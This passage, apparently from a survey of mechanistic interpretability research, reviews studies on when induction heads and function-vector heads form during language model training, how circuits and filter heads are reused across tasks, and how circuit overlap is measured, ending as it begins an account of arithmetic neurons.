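The training settings determine when induction heads appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences the model reads before each update of its weights, and the context length C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. They estimated that prefix-matching scores begin to rise after U updates, where

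U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces updates by 23 percent, but each update uses twice as much text, so tokens rise by 55 percent. Doubling the context length reduces updates by 35 percent and raises tokens by 30 percent. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the 2022 study therefore does not apply to all training setups.

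Longer contexts delay induction in Muşat and colleagues' theory. In language model experiments, they reduced the number of updates needed for induction to form but increased the number of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with another study by noting that a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also supplies more text per update and more repetition. The theory includes only the added difficulty of finding the token, because its model always learns from the exact average gradient and each item appears once before the query.

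Repetition in the data mainly affects how strong the heads become. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens, prefix-matching scores rose at different rates but began rising at about the same time. Induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain little repetition.

The researchers then generated text from the pair statistics of real web pages and controlled two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that occurred earlier in the sequence. Reliability is the probability that such a token is followed by the same token as before. With a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, or the reverse, 9 percent of tokens complete a repeated pair, but induction heads formed only when reliability was 0.9. Copying lowers the loss only if the copied token is usually right.

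A third experiment used entirely artificial text. Judged by prefix-matching score, induction heads formed only if each token affected which token was likely to come next, although there was partial induction by other measures without this. Two other properties of natural language, groups of words that behave alike and a few very common words among many rare ones, mattered only when the text had barely enough repetition for induction heads to form.

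Learning induction earlier does not always make a model better. When training was fixed at 1 billion tokens, increasing the batch size up to 64 sequences made induction appear earlier and lowered the final loss. Larger batches raised the final loss again, probably because they left the model with too few updates.

### Which texts drive formation

If induction heads appear suddenly, one possible cause is a sudden run of especially useful training text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this by estimating how much each training sample contributed to a particular head. They used influence functions, a statistical method for estimating what would change if training gave one sample slightly more weight. The influence of a sample z is

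I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the sample, ∇f is the gradient of a measure of how well the head performs induction, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss. All three are computed only for the head's own weights. A sample scores highly if training on it would move those weights in a direction that improves induction.

The researchers applied this method to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The top 10 percent of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents, database records and meaningless text that repeated "Aczg". In the smallest model, samples that influenced one induction head tended to influence the other induction heads, but overlapped much less with the samples that influenced other kinds of heads.

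To check the estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained the models on modified data. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, made induction heads form later, and repeating those samples made them form earlier. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. The heads eventually became about equally strong in all versions.

Chen and colleagues divided training into intervals of 100 steps (a step is one update) and found that these influential samples were spread evenly. They then replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential samples from earlier or later intervals. Replacements from any interval worked much better than random samples. Induction scores even continued to rise when the model learned from only a random 5 percent of the samples in the 1,400 to 1,500 interval. The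 heads therefore seem to form gradually, with an effect that becomes visible suddenly, as Muşat and colleagues' theory would predict. However, the finding of an even spread applies only to a period around the phase change, because measuring influence for the whole of training would have required too much computation.

Training on texts that share little except repetition strengthened the same heads, as one would expect if the heads learn a rule that works on any content. If the model instead learned a separate copying rule for each kind of text, as the heuristic account holds, each rule would need its own training examples.

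Chen and colleagues found that token-loss difference rose and fell with induction scores when they repeated or removed influential samples. They present this result as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But token-loss difference mainly reflects copying, and removing repetitive text also reduces the training of any other component that uses repetition. The experiment therefore shows little about few-shot accuracy.

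In another experiment, a language model extracted patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent in all four model sizes. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns from the smallest model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from the larger model's own influential samples raised it only to 0.521. Much the same features of the data therefore appear to be useful across these sizes.

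### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Function-vector heads form much later than induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt measured both kinds of heads at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Pythia models read about 2.1 million tokens per step, so these steps correspond to roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores rose slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards.

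Some heads changed roles during training. Many of the heads that ended with the highest function-vector scores had earlier scored about as high on induction as the specialised induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt did not see heads change in the other direction, since the heads that ended as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

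One possible explanation is that induction is a simple mechanism that some heads learn first and replace when a more effective one becomes available. This fits the evidence that induction heads form before function-vector heads, and that heads change from the first kind to the second but not back. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

The other explanation is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention becomes more varied, even though they can still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy.

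The checkpoints cannot show whether induction is necessary for the later mechanism to form. A head well placed to find relevant earlier tokens might learn induction first because it is easier, and could have learned to represent tasks without it. Testing this requires training a model in which induction heads cannot develop normally.

### Training with less reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues did this with the model whose loss left out tokens that an induction head could have predicted. They call the training method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The token at position j does not count towards the loss if

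(xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) = (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for some earlier position i

In "the cat sat and the cat ran", the second "cat" does not count because the pair "the cat" has occurred before. The second "the" and the word "ran" count because "and the" and "cat ran" are new pairs.

Having 31.7 percent fewer training targets does not explain the Hapax model's 66 percent drop in accuracy at copying random sequences. At step 5,000, a control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random had an accuracy of 93.5 percent, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7 percent, while the Hapax model had reached only 13.3 percent.

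More direct methods of preventing induction had failed because models kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. When the researchers penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a small model ended up with about three times as many strong induction heads as usual.

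Hapax changed how the heads developed. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads abruptly reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. In the Hapax model, only one head passed 0.8, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Many of the remaining heads with relatively high scores did not copy. Of the ten highest-scoring heads, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

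Function-vector heads formed anyway. The table shows the two models' few-shot accuracy by type of task. In the last two columns, no example in the prompt has the same answer as the query.

| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, answer absent | Hapax, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
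| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Hapax's overall lead of 22.1 to 15.1 percent when the answer is absent from the examples probably overstates its benefit. During training, tokens that counted towards the loss never completed a repeated pair, so the model learned to avoid such repeats. In a few-shot prompt, every answer follows the same separator, so repeating an earlier answer would complete a repeated pair. Avoiding repeats therefore helps when the right answer is not in the examples and hurts when it is. On whole passages, the Hapax model scored 18.1 percent when the answer was absent but only 9.4 percent when it was present.

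Translation and the tasks on word forms and meanings allow a fairer comparison, because leaving out examples with the right answer made almost no difference there. The Hapax model did better on both kinds of task. When the answer was absent from the examples, the two models also began to improve at similar points in training. Function-vector heads and this kind of few-shot ability can therefore develop without the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads.

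A weaker version of the stepping-stone conjecture could still be true, because Hapax reduces copying without removing it, and the remaining induction might be enough to help function-vector heads form. These heads may also develop from induction heads in ordinary training even if they can form another way. Removing just two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, whereas the Hapax model's accuracy fell more gradually, which suggests that the two models work differently.

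Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that left out near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space in front. Copying accuracy fell by 89 percent, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 percent, or 12.8 percent when the answer was absent. Translation, however, rose to 7.9 percent, above both other models. The lower average does not show that few-shot ability needs induction, because the stricter rule left out 52.5 percent of tokens, many of which could have taught the model something other than copying.

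The main results come from one training run per method at 1 billion parameters. Two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Both models had very low accuracy on some tasks, such as antonyms, where the ordinary model scored 0.7 percent and the Hapax model 2.2 percent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about abilities that appear only in larger models.

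### Training with extra copying

If strong induction heads helped other forms of in-context learning to develop, extra training on copying might improve few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz tested this with the models they had trained on text that included repeated random sequences. Each inserted sequence consisted of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same tokens again. In a second version the repeated tokens were in reverse order, and in a third a coin flip decided between the two orders each time. The chance of inserting such a sequence before a natural text was 50 percent at the start of training and fell steadily to zero. All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation.

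At the two smaller sizes, training with inserted sequences slightly increased the number of heads with a positive induction score among the top-scoring heads in each layer, from three to five at 0.13 billion parameters and from seven to eight at 0.5 billion. Few-shot accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed. The best version with inserted sequences scored 22.5 percent at the smallest size, compared with 22.7 percent for natural text alone, and 23.9 percent at the middle size, compared with 23.6 percent. Results were also similar on 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

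At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had 12 such induction heads, while the one that practised forward copying had six. The natural-text model was also clearly better on the simpler tasks, although the two models' benchmark scores were almost equal. So practice at copying does not reliably produce more induction heads, and the experiment at this size does not test the effect of having more.

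Training on reversed copying had even less effect on the heads. Reversed copying requires heads that attend to the token before an earlier match, and these remained very weak at every size, scoring at most about 0.04. Training on examples of a behaviour is evidently not enough to produce the corresponding type of head.

The inserted sequences also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and is lower for better models, rose from 21.8 to at least 25.8 at the smallest size and from 14.1 to 14.9 at the largest. Because the total computation was fixed, every inserted sequence replaced some natural text, and having less of it could have cancelled out a small benefit from the extra copying. Sabry and Belz used only random tokens, so richer repetition, such as a phrase repeated in different words, might have a different effect.

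## Reuse of the same components across different tasks

A language model can do many more tasks than it has attention heads, so it must use some heads for several tasks. Two tasks share a component if both depend on it, but they share an operation only if the component does the same thing in both, such as copying a word that earlier heads have selected. Tasks might share a component that doesn't explain how the model does any of them, just as all the programs on a computer need its power supply.

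### Naming a recipient and naming a colour

Most early circuit studies explained a single task, so it was unclear whether a model needs a new circuit for each task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model. In the name task, a prompt mentions Matthew and Robert, then continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the right answer is "Matthew". In the colour task, the prompt gives a solved example with other objects, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil.

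The researchers traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one connection. They changed the output of one head and let only a chosen later component respond, while the other heads kept their original activations. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer, then searched for the heads that affect those, and continued backwards through the model.

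The circuit for names has three steps.

1. **Detecting the repetition.** Induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, detect that "Robert" has occurred before.
2. **Inhibition.** Inhibition heads write a signal at the final position that steers later heads away from "Robert".
3. **Copying.** Mover heads attend to the names and copy whatever they attend to. Because of the inhibition signal, this is mostly "Matthew".

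A negative mover head also attends to the second "Robert" and lowers its logit. This head has the largest direct effect of any on this task.

The colour circuit begins and ends with mostly the same heads as the name circuit. Induction and duplicate-token heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and mover heads copy a colour. In between, the colour circuit uses content gatherer heads where the name circuit uses inhibition heads. Content gatherer heads carry the word "pencil" from the question to the final position, which helps the mover heads find the right colour. Blocking the final position from reading the question through these heads reduced accuracy from 49.6 to 35 percent, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to random heads from those layers had no effect.

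Merullo and colleagues counted the heads that ranked in the top 2 percent for importance. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 percent) were in both. The other seven were the three inhibition heads, the negative mover head and three content gatherers. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. A circuit that other researchers had found for comparing numbers shares almost nothing with the circuit for names. The percentage depends on the cutoff, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

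### Predicting the effect of an edit

GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three colours in the list, so its errors came from choosing the wrong one. The inhibition heads could have helped, but they spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one. The negative mover head attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, so it was largely inactive.

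Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, and the model made no new mistakes. Editing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 percent, and editing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1 percent.

The higher accuracy alone is weak evidence of reuse, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress, and the negative mover head lowers the logit of anything it attends to. The effect on the mover heads, which they did not edit, is more informative. In the name task, inhibition heads work by redirecting the mover heads. If the same connection exists in the colour task, correcting the inhibition heads should make the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer. On prompts the model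 had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percent, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

This is stronger evidence than the 78 percent overlap, because the researchers learned how one group of heads affects another in the name task and used this to predict the result in a task with different words and sentence structure. The inhibition and mover heads therefore seem to form a general mechanism for choosing among alternatives.

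The researchers had to supply the correct inhibition signal, so the experiment does not show that GPT-2 Medium normally uses the whole mechanism in the colour task. They suggest the model can't produce this signal itself because information about the requested object arrives too late. The content gatherers are in nearly the same layers as the inhibition heads, so the inhibition heads may run before that information is complete.

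### Filter heads

Selecting an item from a list is a more general operation. Programmers call it filtering, and it requires a list and a predicate, a test that each item passes or fails. If a prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asks for the fruit, the predicate is "is this a fruit?". *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) identifies heads in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that apply such predicates.

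These filter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the item that satisfies the predicate. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that a head's query at this position represents the predicate and each key represents the meaning of an item.

To test this, they saved the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and patched them into a prompt with a different list that asked for something else, such as a vehicle. If the second list contains a scooter and a peach, the model normally answers "Scooter". With the patched queries, it should answer "Peach", even though the text still asks for a vehicle.

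#### Finding the heads

Patching one head was often too weak to change the answer, because other filter heads and backup components counteracted it. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a group of heads that works together. They gave each head a mask value m of 0 or 1 and set its query to

q = m · q_source + (1 − m) · q_destination

A head with m = 1 gets the query from the fruit prompt, and a head with m = 0 keeps its own query. Optimization chose the mask values that most raised the target item's logit relative to those of the other items, with a penalty for each head used. This selected 79 heads, less than 2 percent of the total.

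The researchers used only object categories to select these heads, then tested them on other kinds of question. The causality score is the share of prompts on which the patch makes the target the most probable item in the list. They repeated the search in Gemma-27B, and the table also shows those results.

| What the question asks about | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Category of an object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
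| Profession of a person | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Nationality of a person | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Rhyme with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

The heads work almost as well for professions as for objects but not at all for rhymes. They also lack their usual attention pattern when the question concerns letter counts or alphabetical order. They seem to filter by meaning rather than by sound or spelling. The test used only questions the model could answer, so the model must have some other way to find rhymes.

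The intermediate scores for nationalities and landmarks may reflect information missing from the keys. Adding an instruction before the list to recall each person's nationality raised the nationality score in Llama from 0.504 to 0.625. A similar instruction for landmarks raised the landmark score from 0.576 to 0.670.

#### Ruling out a copied answer

A query from a fruit prompt might represent that prompt's answer, such as "plum", instead of the predicate. Since "plum" resembles "peach" more than "scooter", the patch could still make the model choose the peach. To rule this out, Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none, and the score was still 0.80.

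When researchers patched in the fruit query and then swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item in the second list, the model chose the unrelated item in 78 percent of cases. This is the expected result if the heads find the answer by comparing the query with the keys.

Adding the queries for two predicates, "is this a fruit?" and "is this a vehicle?", produced a query that selected an item of either kind, with a score of 0.65. This suggests that the heads represent predicates as directions, much as function vectors represent tasks.

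#### Transfer between languages and tasks

In Gemma-27B, the researchers moved predicates between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, about the same as within a single language. Moving a predicate from a list on one line to a bulleted list also made little difference. In Llama, the score stayed near 0.8 when the list contained seven wrong items.

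Transfer between tasks was more limited. Heads selected for one task usually worked for others that also require choosing an item, such as naming the first or last item of a category. Transferring a predicate worked less well when one of the tasks asked for the first or last item, perhaps because the query also represented which of several matches to choose.

Filter heads mattered much less for counting and for checking whether an item is present. The table shows Llama's accuracy after the researchers blocked attention from the final token to the prompt in the heads they had found for each task. They used only prompts that the intact model answered correctly.

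| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy, filter heads blocked | Accuracy, random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its multiple-choice letter | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

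Filter heads are necessary for several related tasks, but not for every task that involves a list and a predicate. The model must have another way to count matches or detect a match.

They are also mostly different from function-vector heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues selected 79 of each, and only 7 were in both groups. Patching the queries of function-vector heads transferred the predicate in only 0.2 percent of cases. Blocking function-vector heads lowered accuracy to 88.3 percent, which suggests they help indirectly, perhaps by specifying the form of the answer.

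Smaller models have filter heads too. In Llama-8B, the score was 0.83 for objects and 0.76 for professions, though the heads transferred somewhat less well between tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues also show examples in which filter heads attend to the false statements in a paragraph when the question asks which statements are false, but they did not measure how reliably this works.

#### When the question comes first

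Placing the question before the list changes the mechanism. Llama answers 99.3 percent of prompts correctly in either order, but moving a predicate between two prompts that both begin with the question has almost no effect. In Gemma, the score falls from 0.824 to 0.055 when the question comes first.

Sen Sharma and colleagues explain this by what the model can compute as it reads. If the question comes last, the model can't test the items until it reads the predicate in the question. If the question comes first, the model can test each item immediately and record in the residual stream at that position whether the item matches. At the end of the prompt, it only has to find the item recorded as a match. The researchers compare the first method to lazy evaluation in programming, where a program computes a value only when it needs it, and the second to eager evaluation, where it computes the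 value as soon as it can.

To erase these records, they replaced the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word from a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46.1 percent when the question came first but stayed at 96.1 percent when it came last. In another experiment, they arranged the vectors so that the only item with a positive record was a wrong answer. When the question came first, the model chose that item.

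Both methods can operate at once. In Llama, patching queries from question-first prompts into question-last prompts still transferred the predicate 39.8 percent of the time. Two prompts with the same list and question can therefore rely mainly on different mechanisms, so a failed transfer between them does not show that the model lacks a general mechanism.

### Retrieval heads in long contexts

Different heads can also perform the same operation. Retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024, copy information from a long prompt. To find them, researchers hide a short passage in a long, irrelevant document and ask the model to reproduce the passage. A head counts as a retrieval head at a given step if it attends most to a token in the hidden passage and the model outputs that token. Unlike the test for induction heads, this test does not require the preceding tokens to match.

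Earlier studies identified a fixed set of retrieval heads by averaging over many prompts. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the set changes from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads qualified as retrieval heads at a typical step, but 238 qualified at least once. The sets at two successive steps had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.28, where Jaccard similarity is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

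Masking the heads that were active at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads with the highest averages. This is partly because active heads are defined as those attending to the correct token at that step. The result still shows that a list of a model's most frequent retrieval heads can omit heads that a particular answer depends on.

### Circuits shared by unrelated tasks

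Overlap between the circuits for different tasks is evidence of a common method only if the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap less. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: addition, logical expressions, the name task, a multiple-choice colour task, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

Each task's circuit consisted of the attention heads and whole MLP blocks that ranked in the top 10 percent of components by estimated importance on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so importance was estimated with two faster methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which approximate the effect of patching from gradients or similar quantities.

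They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. Their specificity gap for a task A is

gap = (drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 35 points on average, the gap is 25 points. A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters about as much to that task as the other circuits do.

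The researchers repeated the experiment with individual neurons, the units inside an MLP block. The table also shows consistency, the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

| Parts of the circuit | Method | Consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
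| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit lowers performance on the task about as much as removing its own. Circuits are much more specific to a task when they are made of neurons, but few neurons recur across the task's examples.

Of the 17 components that appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head was an attention sink, which attended 7.9 times as much to the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to relevant tokens regardless of the task.

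These results weaken the argument from overlap. Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues' study, treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those components. The measured overlap also depends heavily on the method. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23. A figure such as 78 percent therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap that the same method finds between unrelated tasks.

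However, the experiment provides less evidence about attention heads than about whole circuits. In the two Gemma models, more than 90 percent of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Removing any of these circuits deletes most of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so performance unsurprisingly drops on every task. With RelP, which selects more heads in the Gemma models, their gaps were about 13 points, while the gaps in the other three models were close to zero.

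The result also does not undermine the experiments that changed what particular heads attend to. A component that every task needs for some basic purpose would not explain why correcting the inhibition heads redirected the mover heads, or why a fruit query made Llama select a fruit. Filter heads are also more selective than the shared components, since blocking them barely affected Llama's ability to detect whether a match was present.

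Some components belong mainly to one task. When Li and Subramani removed the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit, accuracy fell by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. Addition was the only task with such a clear difference. The experiments did not include multi-step tasks, and components might be more task-specific in larger models.

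### Several mechanisms within one task

Comparing the circuits of two tasks also assumes that each task has one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show that the usual methods can hide several mechanisms in a single circuit.

They measured how well a circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full model G when everything else is ablated. If m is the lead of the correct answer's logit over that of an alternative answer, and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit ablated as well, the circuit's faithfulness is

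f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit works as well as the full model. For example, if the lead is 5 in the full model, 1 in the fully ablated model and 4 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers compared addition with entity binding, in which a prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ask what box D contains. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The two tasks therefore seem to use different mechanisms. Yet when the researchers searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of both tasks, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

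The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28 percent were in both, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a set of prompts even if the model handles different prompts in different ways.

Rai and colleagues then looked for this variety within single tasks. They changed the wording, complexity or subject of a task's prompts, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on other variants. The table combines the results from three models. A circuit transfers if its faithfulness on another variant is close to that of the variant's own circuit.

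| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs without any transfer are the best evidence that tasks use different mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might partly overlap. Even so, a circuit can be much less faithful on the other task than on its own. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for prompts about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

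Induction heads continue repeated sequences, and all nine pairs for this task transferred in both directions, as expected if the mechanism works on arbitrary content. However, the test is limited because it included only three variants.

In the name task, by contrast, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions. The circuit that Merullo and colleagues compared with the colour circuit may therefore describe how a model handles their type of sentence rather than how it identifies recipients in general. Two tasks could use the same operation on some prompts and different operations on others.

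### One head, different roles

A head can do different things in different circuits. For example, Wang found heads that suppress correct answers in one task and support them in another, and Yang and colleagues found lexical task heads that often produce different outputs in different tasks.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines how models make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. Heads that matter for agreement in two languages tend to attend to the same kinds of words in both, especially in languages that change the verb to match the subject. This suggests that the heads perform the same operation in both languages, though attention patterns alone don't show what the heads output.

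Two tasks can also share an operation even when searches for the heads behind them return different sets. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies heads behind contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches on different relations between words did not select identical sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a common component whose effect carried over to other families of relations. The paper argues that the important question is whether the heads for different tasks work in isolation, not whether the sets are identical.

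In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested what the same heads do when only the task changes. Each prompt gave three numbered facts about whether arrows connect certain points, then asked whether the arrow in fact 1 or fact 2 was present. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they calculated the average difference between early activations on the two questions. Adding this difference to the activations on a prompt about fact 1 should make the model answer about fact 2, as a task vector would. On all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers, the edit changed the model's answer to the one for the other question.

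The edit also changed which fact later heads responded to. Mohapatra and Bassett measured how much a head's output changed when each fact switched from absent to present. For one head in Gemma, the share of this response due to fact 2 rose by 97.1 percentage points after the edit, although the question in the text was still about fact 1. For a corresponding head in Qwen, the share rose by 91.8 points.

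The heads may still be performing the same operation, outputting whichever fact is requested, with the edit changing only which fact that is. A filter head similarly performs the same comparison whether its query represents fruit or vehicles. In both cases, this is like calling the same function with a different argument.

The effects of one head on another are harder to explain this way. In a related experiment on Falcon-H1-1.5B, the researchers asked the model either whether a direct arrow connected two points or whether a path through a third point did. They shifted the output of an early head by a fixed amount and measured the effect on later components. When they changed the question from the path to the direct arrow but kept the facts in the prompt the same, the early head's effect on one later head more than doubled, and its effect on another went from clearly negative to slightly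 positive.

To see whether such differences matter for prediction, Mohapatra and Bassett built linear rules that predict the change in a later head's output from a change in an earlier head's. For each prompt, they fitted one rule before the edit that switches the task and one after it. They then changed the earlier head's output in a new way. The rule for the current task predicted the result with less squared error than the average of the two rules, 53.6 percent less in Gemma but only 5.0 percent less in Qwen. The earlier head's effect therefore depends strongly on the task in Gemma and only slightly in Qwen, at least for this pair of heads.

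Each of the heads they followed also contributes little to the answer on its own. With the edit still in place, restoring one of the two later heads to its original output reversed less than 2 percent of the edit's effect on the answer in either model.

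## What general mechanisms imply for the heuristic account

Language models reuse some attention heads across tasks, but much of the evidence for the heuristic account concerns neurons in the MLP blocks. A model could therefore contain general components and still get most of its answers from narrow rules. Whether such a model would support the account depends on what the account's proponents claim.

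### The proponents' case

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* claims that heuristics are all a network has and suggests, with less confidence, that learning and combining more of them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. It cites a study of transformers on synthetic tasks as evidence that networks can combine their heuristics in new ways. It also suggests that backup heads exist because a network learned several similar heuristics at the same time. The post's most modest goal for interpretability is to break down the prediction of a single token into perhaps a thousand to a million heuristics. Such a list would explain that prediction but might not show what the model would do with a different prompt.

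### How models do arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, provide much more detailed evidence. They asked whether language models follow a general procedure for arithmetic, like the column addition children learn, or recall memorized answers. They studied four models and reported their main results for Llama3-8B, which represents every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token. Each prompt was a problem such as "226 − 68 =", with no solved examples.

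Researchers first patched activations from other problems, such as "21 + 17 =", into each attention head and MLP block. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one number or from the operator to the final position. MLP blocks in the second half of the model then raised the logit of the right answer. Together these components reproduced almost all of the model's performance, with a faithfulness of 0.96.

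The researchers then examined individual neurons. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(h) = Σ aₙ(h) vₙ

Each neuron n has an activation aₙ, which depends on the input, and adds a fixed vector vₙ in proportion to that activation. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45 percent of the neurons important for one operation were not important for any other.

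One of these neurons, in layer 24, is highly active on subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180. Its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range, including 158, the correct answer to "226 − 68 =". It cannot single out 158 by itself. But suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers that end in 8, a third raises the logits of numbers from 140 to 160, and each of the three adds 1 to every logit it raises. Then the logit of 158 rises by 3, while no other number's logit rises by more than 2.

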